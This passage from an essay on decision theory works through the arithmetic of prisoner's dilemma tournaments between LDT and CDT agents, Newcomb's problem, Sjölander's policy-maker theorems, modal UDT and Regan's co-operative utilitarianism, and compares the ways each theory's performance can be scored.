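Take the same payoffs as before (3, 2, 1 and 0). An LDT agent reasons that the other 98 will do whatever it does. If they all cooperate, it gets 2 from each of them and nothing from the CDT agent, which makes 196. If they all defect, it gets 1 from everyone, which makes 99. So it cooperates. The CDT agent takes its opponents' moves as given, defects because defecting dominates, and collects 3 × 99 = 297. (Arbital's page gives no totals for this line-up. The tournament figures here and below are fresh arithmetic from the payoffs.)

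| How to score | LDT agent | CDT agent | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed population: 99 LDT agents and 1 CDT agent | 196 | 297 | CDT |
| Replacement: one seat against 99 LDT agents | 198 | 297 | CDT |
| Universal adoption: 100 agents with the same theory | 198 | 99 | LDT |
| Rank alone: the 99 LDT agents care only about not being beaten | 99 | 99 | tie |

The CDT agent leads by 101 in the first row and 99 in the second. In the mixed population, it earns 1 more than an LDT agent does from each of their 98 shared opponents and wins their own match 3 to 0. The lead is slightly smaller in the replacement test because the LDT agent no longer faces a defector and gets 2 from each of its 99 opponents. Universal adoption reverses the order, as in the twin game, because each CDT agent then faces only other defectors.

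In the last row, the agents have a different goal. A defector always finishes ahead of a cooperator in a tournament like this, so LDT agents who care only about not being outscored will defect. Each then scores 97 points fewer, and they tie. If they wanted to finish strictly ahead of the CDT agent, they couldn't. Jaime Sevilla Molina, commenting on Arbital, calls that version of the game rigged and adds that a CDT agent in the same position couldn't win it either. Caring about rank can still make sense. If the leader can use its lead to take over later, an agent that wants points in the long run may have to care about its rank now.

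These results depend on the agents being unable to read each other's code. If they could, each LDT agent would cooperate with the other 98 and defect against the CDT agent, scoring 197 points, while the CDT agent would score 99. The CDT agent therefore gets two thirds of its 297 points because the agents are anonymous.

Hofstadter (1985) describes in *Metamagical Themas* a tournament of this form played for money. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C or D once, as their move against all nineteen others. With payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would get $95 and the others $54 each. He told the players to maximise their own money and not to try to be the winner. He explained that they should be happier with $30 as one of eleven cooperators, even though the nine defectors would get $63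 each, than with $19 when everyone defects. Fourteen players defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each.

Hofstadter had hoped for twenty Cs. In his view, if reason determines an answer, it determines the same one for every rational player, so the only real options were $57 and $19. He calls players who reason this way, and count on each other to do so, *superrational*. But a superrational player may not be able to count on all nineteen others. If $k$ players make the same choice and the rest defect, each of the $k$ gets $3(k-1)$ dollars by cooperating and $19 by defecting, so cooperation is better only for a group of at least eight. A group of six would have done better to defect. The six who actually cooperated weren't linked by shared reasoning, since one had tossed a coin and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. So the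 contest is poor evidence about how LDT agents would fare, though it shows how few of Hofstadter's friends reasoned like them.

### Changing the mixture

The same question about numbers applies to the original tournament. Let $k$ of the $N$ players follow LDT and the rest follow CDT. An LDT agent gets $2(k-1)$ if all the LDT agents cooperate and $N-1$ if they all defect, so it cooperates only if

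$$2(k-1) > N-1.$$

This is equivalent to $k-1 > N-k$, meaning that most of an LDT agent's opponents must also be LDT agents. With these payoffs, when the LDT agents switch together from defecting to cooperating, each gains 1 against every other LDT agent and loses 1 against every outsider.

If they do cooperate, a CDT agent gets 3 from each of the $k$ LDT agents and 1 from each of the other $N-k-1$ CDT agents, so its lead is

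$$\big(3k + (N-k-1)\big) - 2(k-1) = N+1.$$

The $k$ cancels out. In a tournament of 100, the CDT agents lead by 101 points whether there is one of them or 49. More exactly, 101 is the gap between any defector and any cooperator, whatever theories they follow. The mixed-population comparison therefore reports the difference between two moves, and it ranks the theories only in so far as they choose different ones. (A constant gap is peculiar to payoffs like these. With Hofstadter's, a defector led a cooperator by $28 when six people cooperated, and would have led by $41 if nineteen had.)

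The replacement test's result depends more on the mixture. The test fixes 99 players and leaves one seat empty, and $m$ is the number of LDT agents among the 99.

| LDT agents among the other 99 | LDT agent in the blank seat | CDT agent in the blank seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 99 | 99 |
| 50 | 100 | 99 |
| 51 to 99 | $2m$ | $2m + 99$ |

So CDT's advantage in this test disappears when LDT agents are in the minority. With exactly 50 LDT agents, the theory in the blank seat determines whether there are enough of them to cooperate, and LDT scores one point higher.

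Suppose that each of the 100 seats has its own designer, who picks a theory to get as many points as possible for that seat. A population of 51 LDT agents and 49 CDT agents is in equilibrium. The LDT agents get 100 points each and the CDT agents get 201 each. If one LDT agent's designer switched to CDT, the remaining 50 LDT agents would stop cooperating and everyone would get 99. If one CDT agent's designer switched to LDT, that seat would get 102 instead of 201. Populations with more than 51 LDT agents aren't in equilibrium, because any LDT agent's designer could gain 99 points for their seat by switching to CDT.

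Populations with few or no LDT agents can also be stable. With 49 or fewer, everybody defects and gets 99 points. No designer can change that by switching alone, so designers have no reason either to switch or to stay put. But with exactly 50, a CDT agent's designer gains a point by switching to LDT, because that sets off cooperation.

At the mixed equilibrium the average payoff is about 149, compared with 198 if everyone used LDT. The LDT agents do barely better than under universal defection, and the CDT agents get nearly all the benefit of the LDT agents' cooperation. But the calculation assumes that the designers choose independently. If their choices were perfectly correlated, each would compare 198 if all agents used LDT with 99 if all used CDT, and they would all choose LDT. The disagreement between the theories therefore also applies to how one thinks about the designers' choices.

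### Choosing an agent to submit

An earlier version of the counterexample, called *2TDT-1CDT* and dating from 2009, has only one designer. Wei Dai imagines a host who has built two AI players that run TDT. One's goal is to get paperclips and the other's is to get staples, so neither's success serves the other's goal. The designer submits a third player, and the host's two AIs read its code. The host then picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without telling either which opponent it faces. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

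Suppose the designer submits a CDT agent. A TDT agent in the game then has an even chance of facing the other TDT agent or the CDT agent. Cooperating is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 2.5,$$

and defecting is worth 1, since its fellow would defect too. It cooperates, and the CDT agent gets 6 if the host picks it. If the designer submits a TDT agent instead, everyone cooperates and the submitted agent gets 5. So submitting CDT is better by 1. That holds even for a designer who follows TDT, because the two AIs read the submitted code and any effect on their moves is an ordinary causal one.

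Wei Dai's larger reward for cooperation keeps the two TDT agents cooperating even though half of their possible opponents will exploit them. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a TDT agent facing the same odds would average 1 whether it cooperated or defected, so it would have no reason to prefer cooperating.

One response is that the TDT agents could adopt a policy of defecting whenever they read CDT code, so that submitting CDT would earn 1 and submitting TDT would earn 5. A TDT agent that carries out this threat loses 1.5 in expectation, but a designer who foresees the threat will submit TDT, so the agents won't have to carry it out. The threat doesn't help in another version of the story, where a child is born in each of two parallel universes full of TDT agents. Alice follows TDT, while Bob has a random mutation that makes him use CDT. Both spend their lives playing prisoner's dilemmas with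 neighbours who can't tell which theory they follow. Bob gets 6 a game and Alice gets 5, and no threat by the neighbours could have prevented Bob's mutation.

A defender of TDT can also say that a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it would do as well as Bob, and nobody thinks that cardboard is rational. But cardboard with "take one box" written on it would beat every CDT agent at Newcomb's problem, so LDT's supporters can't make much of this argument without weakening their own favourite example. They can fairly say that the cardboard does well only in the game someone wrote it for. A theory has to choose a move in every game, and one tournament isn't enough to judge how well it does so.

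### An LDT agent out of step

Arbital makes a similar point in one of its two replies to the 99-to-1 tournament. It replaces the CDT agent with "LDT-Prime", a logical agent whose algorithm differs slightly from the others', so that it does not see itself as moving in lockstep with them. LDT-Prime defects and scores 297, the same as the CDT agent, and it still does better than a CDT agent on other Newcomblike problems. So the CDT agent's score did not depend on anything specific to CDT.

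The same 101-point gap can arise without any CDT agents. Suppose 100 LDT agents are split into groups of 60 and 40, and each agent's choice matches those of its own group but is independent of the other group's. Agents in the larger group cooperate, because most of their opponents belong to their own group, and they score 118 each. Agents in the smaller group defect and score 219 each.

The scores depend on which theory has the majority, not just on the size of each group. If 60 CDT agents meet 40 LDT agents, everyone defects and gets 99 points. If 60 LDT agents meet 40 CDT agents, the LDT agents get 118 and the CDT agents get 219. A minority can therefore exploit an LDT majority but never a CDT majority. Even so, members of the LDT majority score 19 points more than members of the CDT majority. An agent that cares about points will prefer to be in the LDT majority, while one that cares about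 rank will prefer the CDT majority, where it ties with everyone else instead of finishing behind the minority.

I find a different weakness in the LDT-Prime reply more troubling.

If a slight change to the code breaks the lockstep, LDT agents built by different people won't be in lockstep either. Each will then defect, and LDT's score under universal adoption falls from 198 to 99 unless all hundred agents are exact copies. If a slight change doesn't break it, LDT-Prime is still in step with the rest, so it cooperates and gets 198. LDT's supporters generally hope that the correlation survives differences in code, since otherwise cooperation between LDT agents would have little practical importance. But the more robust they take the correlation to be, the more unusual LDT-Prime has to be to fall out of step. As usual with logical dependences, anyone describing the case has to stipulate which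 algorithms are in step.

A further difficulty arises when the agents have identical code but different surroundings. Suppose 99 identical updateless agents are in blue rooms and one is in a red room. The agent in the red room could notice that it is the only one there, defect against the 99 others, and get 297 points. But an updateless agent chooses its policy before it learns the colour of its room. A policy of defecting only in a red room gives it a 1% chance of 297 points and a 99% chance of 196, an average of 197.01. Cooperating in either room gives it 198, so it cooperates even in the red room. The same reasoning applies to LDT-Prime if it regards itself as one of a hundred agents, any of which might have received the piece of code that differs. It gets 297 points only if it treats that difference as something it knew from the start.

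### Fair to whom?

Arbital's other reply is that the contest is unfair. When an LDT agent takes the CDT agent's place, its opponents mirror its choice, which they don't do for a CDT agent. If the LDT agent defected, it would get 99, while the CDT agent gets 297 by defecting. From the LDT agent's point of view, the two agents face different payoffs.

Arbital illustrates this with a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, a perfect predictor bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output in this situation is to pick up the bill. An LDT agent leaves the bill there. A CDT agent takes it and laughs at the LDT agent for passing it up. The CDT agent thinks they both had the same opportunity, because the predictor has left and the past is fixed. The LDT agent thinks their opportunities differed, because the orphanage would have been bombed only if the LDT algorithm's output was to take the bill.

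The analogy between the bomber and the tournament is weaker than it looks. The bomber penalises one particular algorithm, which violates the fairness condition on almost any reading. Opponents in the tournament can't single out an algorithm this way because they can't see which agent they are playing, and an LDT agent will meet plenty of mirrors in any population made up mostly of LDT agents. Arbital grants that the tournament seems in some sense natural or realistic, and that the orphanage case, taken at face value, is technically enough to refute the claim that LDT succeeds on a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT.

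A better defence of the unfairness reply compares the tournament with Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's predictor matches the choice of every contestant, whatever their theory, while the tournament gives only one kind of contestant opponents who choose as it does. So an LDT agent can consistently call Newcomb's problem fair and the tournament unfair. The obvious remedy is to have each contestant play 99 copies of itself, which is universal adoption, and LDT then wins by 198 to 99. A causal theorist will object that this changes the opponents as well as the contestant, and that anyone would do well if given 99 cooperators to play against.

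This dispute also appears in the comments on Arbital's page, where Sevilla Molina denies that LDT loses at all. He calculates that an LDT agent who faces 99 other LDT agents and one CDT agent gets 198 by cooperating, whereas a CDT agent in its place would defect and get 100. But that agent would get 100 only if the other LDT agents switched to defecting too. They have no reason to, and if they keep cooperating, it gets 3 × 99 + 1 = 298.

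A later comment in the exchange proposes the replacement test as the rule for fair comparisons, and objects to any contest that puts each agent in a different universe. In the comment's example, a blank seat faces one CDT agent and 100 LDT agents. An LDT agent in that seat gets 200 and a CDT agent gets 301. The rule is sensible, but it favours CDT in this example.

It also leaves open whether the other players' code or their moves stay fixed. With 99 LDT agents in the field, the choice makes no difference, because they cooperate whether the last seat goes to an LDT agent or a CDT agent. The unfairness reply is about what would happen if the LDT agent defected. Since the agent doesn't defect, the reply can't change the scores of 198 and 297, only whether they count as a verdict on the theories. But in a field of 50 LDT agents and 49 CDT agents, the others' code can stay the same while their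 moves change with who takes the last seat. LDT is then ahead by 100 to 99 if the code is fixed. Fixing the moves instead means scoring acts again, and defecting earns 99 more than cooperating, as it always does.

### Three at a time

LDT agents lose points in the tournament because they can't identify the defector. In a three-player game, they can lose out even when they can identify the defector. The forum post *Decision Theory Paradox*, from August 2011, describes a host who draws three agents at random from a large population, shows them each other's source code, and privately asks each one whether it cooperates. An agent that defects gets two children, while one that cooperates instead gives three children to each of the other two. Children follow the same theory as their parent. Each agent cares only about having as many children of its own as possible.

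Three TDT agents all cooperate and have six children each. A TDT agent grouped with two "DefectBots", programs that always defect (as CDT agents do here), also defects, and all three have two children each. When two TDT agents are grouped with one DefectBot, the TDT agents have three children each if both cooperate and two each if both defect. They therefore cooperate, even though they know the third player will defect, and the DefectBot has eight children. In a two-player dilemma, a TDT agent could cooperate with other TDT agents and defect against DefectBots, but here it has to make the same move towards both of the other players.

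Let $p$ be the share of TDT agents in the population. Averaging over the possible trios gives a TDT agent $2 + 2p + 2p^2$ children and a DefectBot $2 + 6p^2$. The two are equal when $p$ is one half, and the population approaches equal numbers over time. Each agent then has 3.5 children on average, compared with six in a population of only TDT agents. The post puts the TDT agents' rate of reproduction at less than 30% of what it would be without DefectBots, but its own payoffs give 58%. The post also considers a game where defecting gives an agent 200 children and cooperating gives each of the others 201. In that game, DefectBots eventually outnumber TDT agents by 100 to 1.

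"CliqueBots" do better than either TDT agents or DefectBots. They cooperate only if both of the other players are CliqueBots, so free riders never benefit from their cooperation. According to the post, they eventually crowd out both other types from any starting mixture.

Several commenters deny that the TDT agents lose, because the agents were told to maximise the number of their own children and did so. A TDT agent in the trio with the DefectBot has three children where it could have had two, and the DefectBot's eight children don't make it worse off. One commenter argues that counting shares of the population instead wrongly treats the dilemma as a zero-sum game. Another points out that if the TDT agents all turned into CliqueBots, they would have far more children in the long run. The reply is that those extra children would be born to the agents' descendants, whom the agents don't care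 about.

*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, published the following month by the same author, explains this solution, which was the intended one. In the puzzle, TDT was judged by its long-term success, but the agents had a purely short-term goal. If they cared about distant descendants, they would cooperate only when both of the others were TDT agents, and they would crowd out the DefectBots. If the host handed out utility instead of children, the original policy would also be best in the long run, because helping a DefectBot would no longer create more DefectBots.

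Even when an agent cares about the distant future, its goal can still differ from what the score measures. An agent that wants as many descendants as possible may prefer a future where it has slightly more of them but they are a minority to one where it has slightly fewer but they are the majority. Scoring by share of the population would count that preferred future as a defeat. Unless the score measures the agent's own goal, a theory can lose even when it does what it was asked to do.

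One commenter in the thread also questions the puzzle's assumption that TDT agents always cooperate when they can read each other's code. The commenter doubts that anyone has specified TDT well enough to show this, since agents in unequal positions might hold out for unequal terms. This problem doesn't arise in the trios, because every TDT agent in them is in the same position.

The CliqueBots win partly because of which other agents are playing. If the population includes agents that always cooperate, two CliqueBots drawn with such an agent will both defect and have five children each, whereas two TDT agents would cooperate and have six each.

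## Theorems about performance

A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, while a list of puzzles or a single tournament covers only the cases it includes. A ranking proved this way therefore doesn't depend on a choice of examples, though the choice of conditions can still be questioned. The fullest attempt to rank decision theories by theorem is Sjölander's paper of June 2026, which defines one measure for all the theories and proves which of them scores highest on it.

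### A policy-maker's measure

Sjölander writes a decision problem as a list of structural equations, a tool from causal inference. Each equation shows how the variables on the right determine the value of the variable on the left, and causation runs only in that direction. Sjölander's version of the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking may itself cause cancer in some people, has four main variables.

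| Variable | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | whether a person has the lesion | background factors $\varepsilon_G$ |
| $A$ | whether they smoke | the lesion, their decision theory $D$, their own model of the world $M$, and background factors $\varepsilon_A$ |
| $Y$ | whether they get cancer | the lesion, smoking, and background factors $\varepsilon_Y$ |
| $U$ | their utility | smoking, cancer, and background factors $\varepsilon_U$ |

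The equation for cancer, for example, is $Y := f_Y(G, A, \varepsilon_Y)$, where the function $f_Y$ can take any form. Each $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects its variable, such as how much the person enjoys tobacco. An "agent" is one complete set of $\varepsilon$ values, and a population is a distribution over such sets. To find out what would happen if an agent were made to smoke, one deletes the equation for $A$, replaces $A$ with "smokes" in the other equations, and computes the remaining variables.

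The agent's model $M$ may be mistaken. $M$ and $D$ have their own equations, omitted here. Since $D$ is a variable like the others, one can also intervene on it by deleting its equation and setting it to $d$ for everybody. This gives $E(U(d))$, the policy-maker's score for theory $d$.

The quantities that EDT and CDT agents maximise do not include $D$, so they can only score acts. The forum post *Third-person counterfactuals* makes the same distinction for agents that are computer programs, separating the question of whether another agent would have done better from the question of whether the same agent would have done better with a different act. The post describes the question about agents as easier to analyse, but suggests that what we really care about is probably the question about acts. Sjölander acknowledges choosing a perspective here, and a causal theorist could reasonably choose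 a different one.

### What the theorems say

The measure alone ranks nothing. Agents may have false beliefs, and a theory may affect its followers by some route other than their acts. (Sjölander imagines that following CDT makes people so introspective that they become unhappy.) Two assumptions exclude these possibilities:

1. Agents have correct models, at least of the quantity that their own theory tells them to maximise.
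2. The theory affects utility only through the act, so that $U(a,d) = U(a)$ for every act $a$ and theory $d$.

Sjölander adds a third candidate, *personal decision theory* (PDT). A PDT agent chooses the act that would be best for itself, maximising $E(U(a,\varepsilon) \mid \varepsilon)$, whereas a CDT agent chooses the act that would be best on average if everyone in the population did it.

Given correct models, all EDT agents choose the same act, because their formula contains only population averages. All CDT agents also choose the same act, the one with the best average effect. Under the second assumption, CDT therefore scores at least as high as any theory that gives everyone the same act, including EDT. PDT scores at least as high as any theory, because each PDT agent chooses the act that is best for that agent.

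In a hypothetical population of 100, each person has a utility of 1 if they do what suits them and 0 if they don't. Ten of them smoke because of the lesion even though smoking doesn't suit them, so their utility is 0.

| | Better off smoking | Better off not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| **Smokes now** | 69 | 10 |
| **Doesn't smoke now** | 1 | 20 |

If everyone smoked, the average would be 0.70, and if nobody did, it would be 0.30. So CDT agents all smoke and score 0.70. EDT agents see that 69 of the 79 smokers are well off (87%), compared with 20 of the 21 non-smokers (95%). They all abstain and score 0.30. PDT agents each do what suits them and score 1. (Sjölander makes the comparison between CDT and PDT with letters for the proportions, and swaps two of them at one point without harm to the argument.)

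Before the policy-maker arrived, 89 of the 100 people were already doing what suited them, so imposing CDT would lower the average from 0.89 to 0.70. This suggests that something is odd about the definition, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares CDT only with theories that give everyone the same act. Sjölander's CDT and EDT agents ignore whatever they know about themselves, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' formulas for CDT and EDT both take account of the agent's observations. If the people in the example could tell which column they were in, CDT and EDT agents would both score 1, because within a column the smokers and non-smokers differ only in what smoking does for them. So in this example the three scores mostly reflect how much each kind of agent knows about itself. Sjölander suspects that some authors meant something like PDT, and notes that for a single agent it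 makes little sense to distinguish causal from evidential utility.

The EDT score has another problem. If everyone follows EDT and nobody smokes, there are no smokers, so an EDT agent cannot be right about their average utility. Sjölander concedes a "touch of circularity" but replies that the model exists before the act and that reality may turn out to match it. The simplest way to make the theorem work is to let EDT agents take their statistics from the population before the intervention. But then they rely on a correlation that their own conversion to EDT has removed, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for abandoning the problem.

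### When the theory affects the prediction

In Newcomb's problem the second assumption fails. Let $A=1$ mean two-boxing and $Y=1$ mean that the predictor expects two-boxing, and let $x$ be the $1,000 and $z$ the $1,000,000. Then

$$U := xA + z(1-Y).$$

The act can't affect the prediction, which comes earlier. The theory can, if the predictor picks up signs of it in the agent's eye movements, body language or neural activity. In that case $D$ affects utility through the prediction as well as through the act, and the theorems no longer apply. One can still calculate the scores directly:

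$$E(U(d)) = x\,P(A(d)=1) + z\,\big(1 - P(Y(d)=1)\big).$$

CDT agents two-box, and EDT agents one-box if the predictor is accurate enough. Let $\Delta$ be how much more often the predictor would expect two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$E(U(\mathrm{CDT})) - E(U(\mathrm{EDT})) = x - z\Delta,$$

so CDT comes out ahead exactly when $\Delta < x/z$, which is 0.001 for the usual amounts. PDT agents also two-box, and they tie with CDT agents as long as the predictor treats the two alike. In fact a PDT agent with a correct model knows what is in the opaque box, so for PDT agents both boxes might as well be transparent.

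Suppose the predictor identifies the agent's theory with 99% accuracy. It then predicts two-boxing for 99% of CDT agents and 1% of EDT agents, so $\Delta$ is 0.98, and EDT agents average $990,000 while CDT agents average $11,000. If the predictor instead uses only age and sex, and fills the box for 60% of agents whatever theory they follow, $\Delta$ is 0, and CDT agents average $601,000 while EDT agents average $600,000.

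EDT agents still one-box in the second case if age and sex were correlated with people's choices in the population the agents learned from. They one-box if the gap between $P(Y=1 \mid A=1)$ and $P(Y=1 \mid A=0)$ exceeds $x/z$. This gap measures correlation, but one-boxing scores higher only if the effect $\Delta$ exceeds the same threshold. EDT therefore scores lower than CDT whenever the gap is above 0.001 and the effect is below 0.001.

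*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) distinguishes two kinds of predictor. A feasible predictor would examine participants, perhaps look up their history, and exploit statistical patterns. Neal argues that people who meet such a predictor, which would be good but far from perfect, should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. On some views of consciousness the simulation would be conscious too, and a participant couldn't tell whether they were the real one or the simulated one. Neal argues that CDT then recommends one-boxing. For a participant who cares about the real one's winnings and has even odds of being the simulation, one-boxing would carry a 50% chance of causing a $1,000,000 payment and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. CDT and EDT agents would then both one-box and tie. Sjölander's equations don't cover this case,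 because in them no act affects the prediction.

On Sjölander's measure, CDT may not beat EDT even with Neal's statistical predictor, a case that seems to favor CDT clearly. Because the boxes are filled before the participant deliberates, the participant's act can't affect the prediction, but the theory participants are taught might. For example, the examiner may know their grades, and a country that taught CDT in its schools would have different school records from one that taught EDT. If those differences led the predictor to expect two-boxing from two more people per thousand in the CDT country, EDT would be ahead by $1,000. Neal's verdict is about which act is rational, so it is compatible with a policy-maker preferring EDT.

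Neither theory is necessarily the best available. Sjölander considers a rule that two-boxes with probability $p$, and shows that the best $p$ can lie strictly between 0 and 1. The simplest case is a predictor that always predicts the more likely act. An agent that two-boxes 49% of the time then always gets the million and averages $1,000,490, which is $490 more than a strict one-boxer gets. Neal reaches a similar conclusion about a predictor that runs several unreliable simulations.

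### A theorem for updateless programs

Other theorems rank an updateless theory first. In these theorems, the agent and its surroundings are both formulas in provability logic, which deals with what can be proved. The agent "modal UDT" searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get that outcome". It starts with the best outcome, works down, and takes the action in the first proof it finds.

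*Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a forum post, proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any given rival if two conditions hold. First, the problem must be provably fair, meaning that agents who act alike provably get the same outcome. Second, modal UDT's axioms must be strong enough to prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets. Fairness then means that modal UDT would get the same outcome as the rival by taking the same action, so modal UDT's search either reaches that action or stops earlier at something at least as good.

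The result is a replacement test, which puts a different agent in the same position. Like PDT's optimality, it holds because the favoured theory is given enough information. No fixed set of axioms is enough for every fair problem, since a problem can still be designed around what the agent can't prove.

The guarantee also fails when something in the environment predicts the agent by proof instead of by running it. Suppose the agent wins one problem if it is provable that it will press a button, and wins another if it is provable that it won't. Either problem is trivial alone, but no agent of this kind can win both, because its choices depend only on what is provable. If arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, and the agent would make the same choice in both problems. A proof that it chooses differently would therefore also prove that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel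 showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Players who reason about each other's code predict each other in this way.

### What changes when agents interact

Sjölander assumes that people act independently and leaves interaction to future work. One can still apply the measure to the prisoner's dilemma by pairing off the members of a population and setting everyone's theory to $d$. The measure is then the universal adoption test, which LDT wins by 2 to 1 per match.

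The theorems no longer hold after this change. An agent that defects gets 3 if everyone else follows LDT and 1 if everyone else follows CDT, so its utility depends on $d$ even with its act held fixed, which violates the second assumption. PDT agents also defect, since defecting is better for each of them whatever the other player does. They get 1, so PDT, which the theorem ranks first, now ties for last. $E(U(d))$ also gives no information about a lone adopter, because it doesn't cover populations in which only one agent has changed theory.

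Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem, because one person's vaccination protects others. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that causal inference generally assumes "no interference", meaning that one person's outcome doesn't depend on anyone else's treatment, and that infectious diseases usually violate this assumption. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* credits Hudgens and Halloran with the remedy of writing each person's outcome as a function of both their own treatment and everyone else's. Researchers can then separate four effects, which *Assessing Spillover Effects of Medications for Opioid Use Disorder* defines for a drug treatment at different levels of coverage.

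The definitions also apply when the treatment is a decision theory. Suppose that members of a large population meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. They know the share $\alpha$ of LDT agents but not which kind of agent they have met. If $\alpha$ is above one half, LDT agents cooperate and get $2\alpha$ per match, while CDT agents defect and get $1 + 2\alpha$. The population average is then $1 + \alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below one half, everyone defects and gets 1.

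| Effect of LDT | What it compares | 75% coverage | Near 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | an LDT agent with a CDT agent at this coverage | −1 | −1 |
| Spillover | a CDT agent at this coverage with one at zero coverage | +1.5 | +2 |
| Total | an LDT agent at this coverage with a CDT agent at zero coverage | +0.5 | +1 |
| Overall | the population average at this coverage with that at zero coverage | +0.75 | +1 |

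The direct effect is the replacement test's result, and the overall effect at full coverage is Sjölander's result. In this game, using LDT slightly harms the agent who uses it and benefits everyone else, but the benefit appears only once more than half the population uses it. The total effect is always the sum of the direct and spillover effects, so two people who quote −1 and +1 can agree on all the facts. The method doesn't determine which number should be used to rank the theories.

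*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends causal diagrams to several strategic agents and represents how each selects its decision rule. These models yield equilibria, but one would have to add a measure of performance to rank decision theories with them.

### Any number of followers

Moral philosophy has a property that covers every level of adoption. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, noticed that utilitarians wanted two things from a theory. Anyone who follows it should produce the best consequences possible in their own situation ("PropAU"), and if everyone follows it, they should produce the best consequences possible as a group ("PropCOP"). Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if its followers, however many there are, together produce the best consequences they can, given what everyone else does. Adaptability implies both PropAU and PropCOP and is stronger than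 the two combined.

The forum post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* illustrates the difficulty using two agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or not. Each number is the value of an outcome for everybody.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Act-utilitarianism tells each agent to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. If neither of the two agents pushes, both have obeyed it, because the outcome would have been worth 0 instead of 6 if only one had pushed. But if both had pushed, the outcome would have been worth 10.

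Regan proves that no "exclusively act-oriented" theory, roughly one that only tells agents which act to do, can be adaptable. In the example, an adaptable theory must tell Whiff not to push if Poof isn't pushing, and must tell Poof the same about Whiff. So when neither pushes, both are doing what the theory requires, but together they miss the best outcome. Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, avoids this problem by prescribing a procedure. Each agent first finds out who else is willing to co-operate, and then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how agents outside it will behave.

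In *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, Sobel (1985) objects that Regan never precisely defines "exclusively act-oriented", which makes it hard to tell how many earlier theories the proof rules out. Sobel also argues that on one reading of "if everyone followed it", no theory can have both PropAU and PropCOP. On Sobel's interpretation, co-operative utilitarianism allows a single agent the same acts as act-utilitarianism, and the two theories differ only for groups. If so, a replacement test could never distinguish them, even though universal adoption of co-operative utilitarianism guarantees 10 and universal adoption of act-utilitarianism may give only 6.

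Regan counts only the consequences of the acts that a theory selects, not those of using its decision procedure. This restriction is much like Sjölander's second assumption, and it would exclude the million that Newcomb's predictor pays to agents of the right kind. A commenter on the forum post objects that someone choosing a theory to follow systematically can't ignore such effects, because other agents act partly on how they expect that person to behave. The post's author replies that the aim was only to find the moral theory that best captures consequentialism.

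Regan's agents also share a goal, which makes it easier to reconcile what is best for a lone follower with what is best for the whole group. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove a result about games where all players receive the same payoff. If everyone uses the same strategy, and no small change to that shared strategy would raise their payoff, then no player can gain by deviating alone, however large the deviation. In Whiff and Poof's game, this condition holds when both push and when neither does, so the theorem does not guarantee the best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' payoffs can differ. Cooperation is the best strategy for everyone to share, but a player who defects alone still gets 1 more than by cooperating.

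One could make the prisoner's dilemma fit Regan's framework by scoring each outcome by the sum of the two players' payoffs. The total is then 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does, and 2 if both defect. An adaptable theory would tell a player to cooperate even with someone certain to defect, because a total of 3 is better than 2. The cooperator would get nothing and the defector 3, but by Regan's standard the cooperator would have done as well as possible.

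## Strategic tests: exploitation, cooperation with copies and stability

Regan's players would cooperate with someone certain to defect, and get nothing for it. Few people would build an agent like that to act for them. They would want one that does well with agents like itself and that nobody else can exploit. Strategic criteria test for properties like these, and no theory has all of them.

### Three requirements for a learning agent

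In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham complain that most work on learning in games never states what a learner should achieve. They propose three requirements for an agent that plays the same two-player game many times and seeks a high average payoff.

- *Targeted optimality*: against opponents from a class that the designer picks in advance, the agent earns almost as much as the best response would.
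- *Safety*: against anyone at all, it earns almost its security level, which is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does.
- *Compatibility*: against a copy of itself, it does about as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without cost to the other.

The agent must reach these levels with high probability and fairly quickly. Powers and Shoham give an algorithm that does so when the target class is *stationary* opponents, who choose every move with the same fixed probabilities. In a tournament over a large collection of games, the algorithm scored higher than its rivals against every opponent except itself, against which a version of "Bully" did better.

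Bully chooses the move that gives it the highest payoff if the other player adapts. In Powers and Shoham's version of Chicken, a player who dares while the other yields gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both dare, each gets 0. Bully always dares, so the new algorithm learns to yield and gets 1 while Bully gets 4. The algorithm is working correctly, because Bully is a stationary opponent and yielding is the best response to it. Targeted optimality therefore requires the algorithm to accept the lower payoff.

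The requirements are also a weak test of how decision theories handle copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects meets all three if the equilibria are those of a single round. Defecting dominates, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so compatibility requires no payoff above 1. A CDT agent therefore passes. To tell the theories apart, a test must check whether copies get the payoff of 2 that both could have had by cooperating.

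### A seller who predicts the buyer

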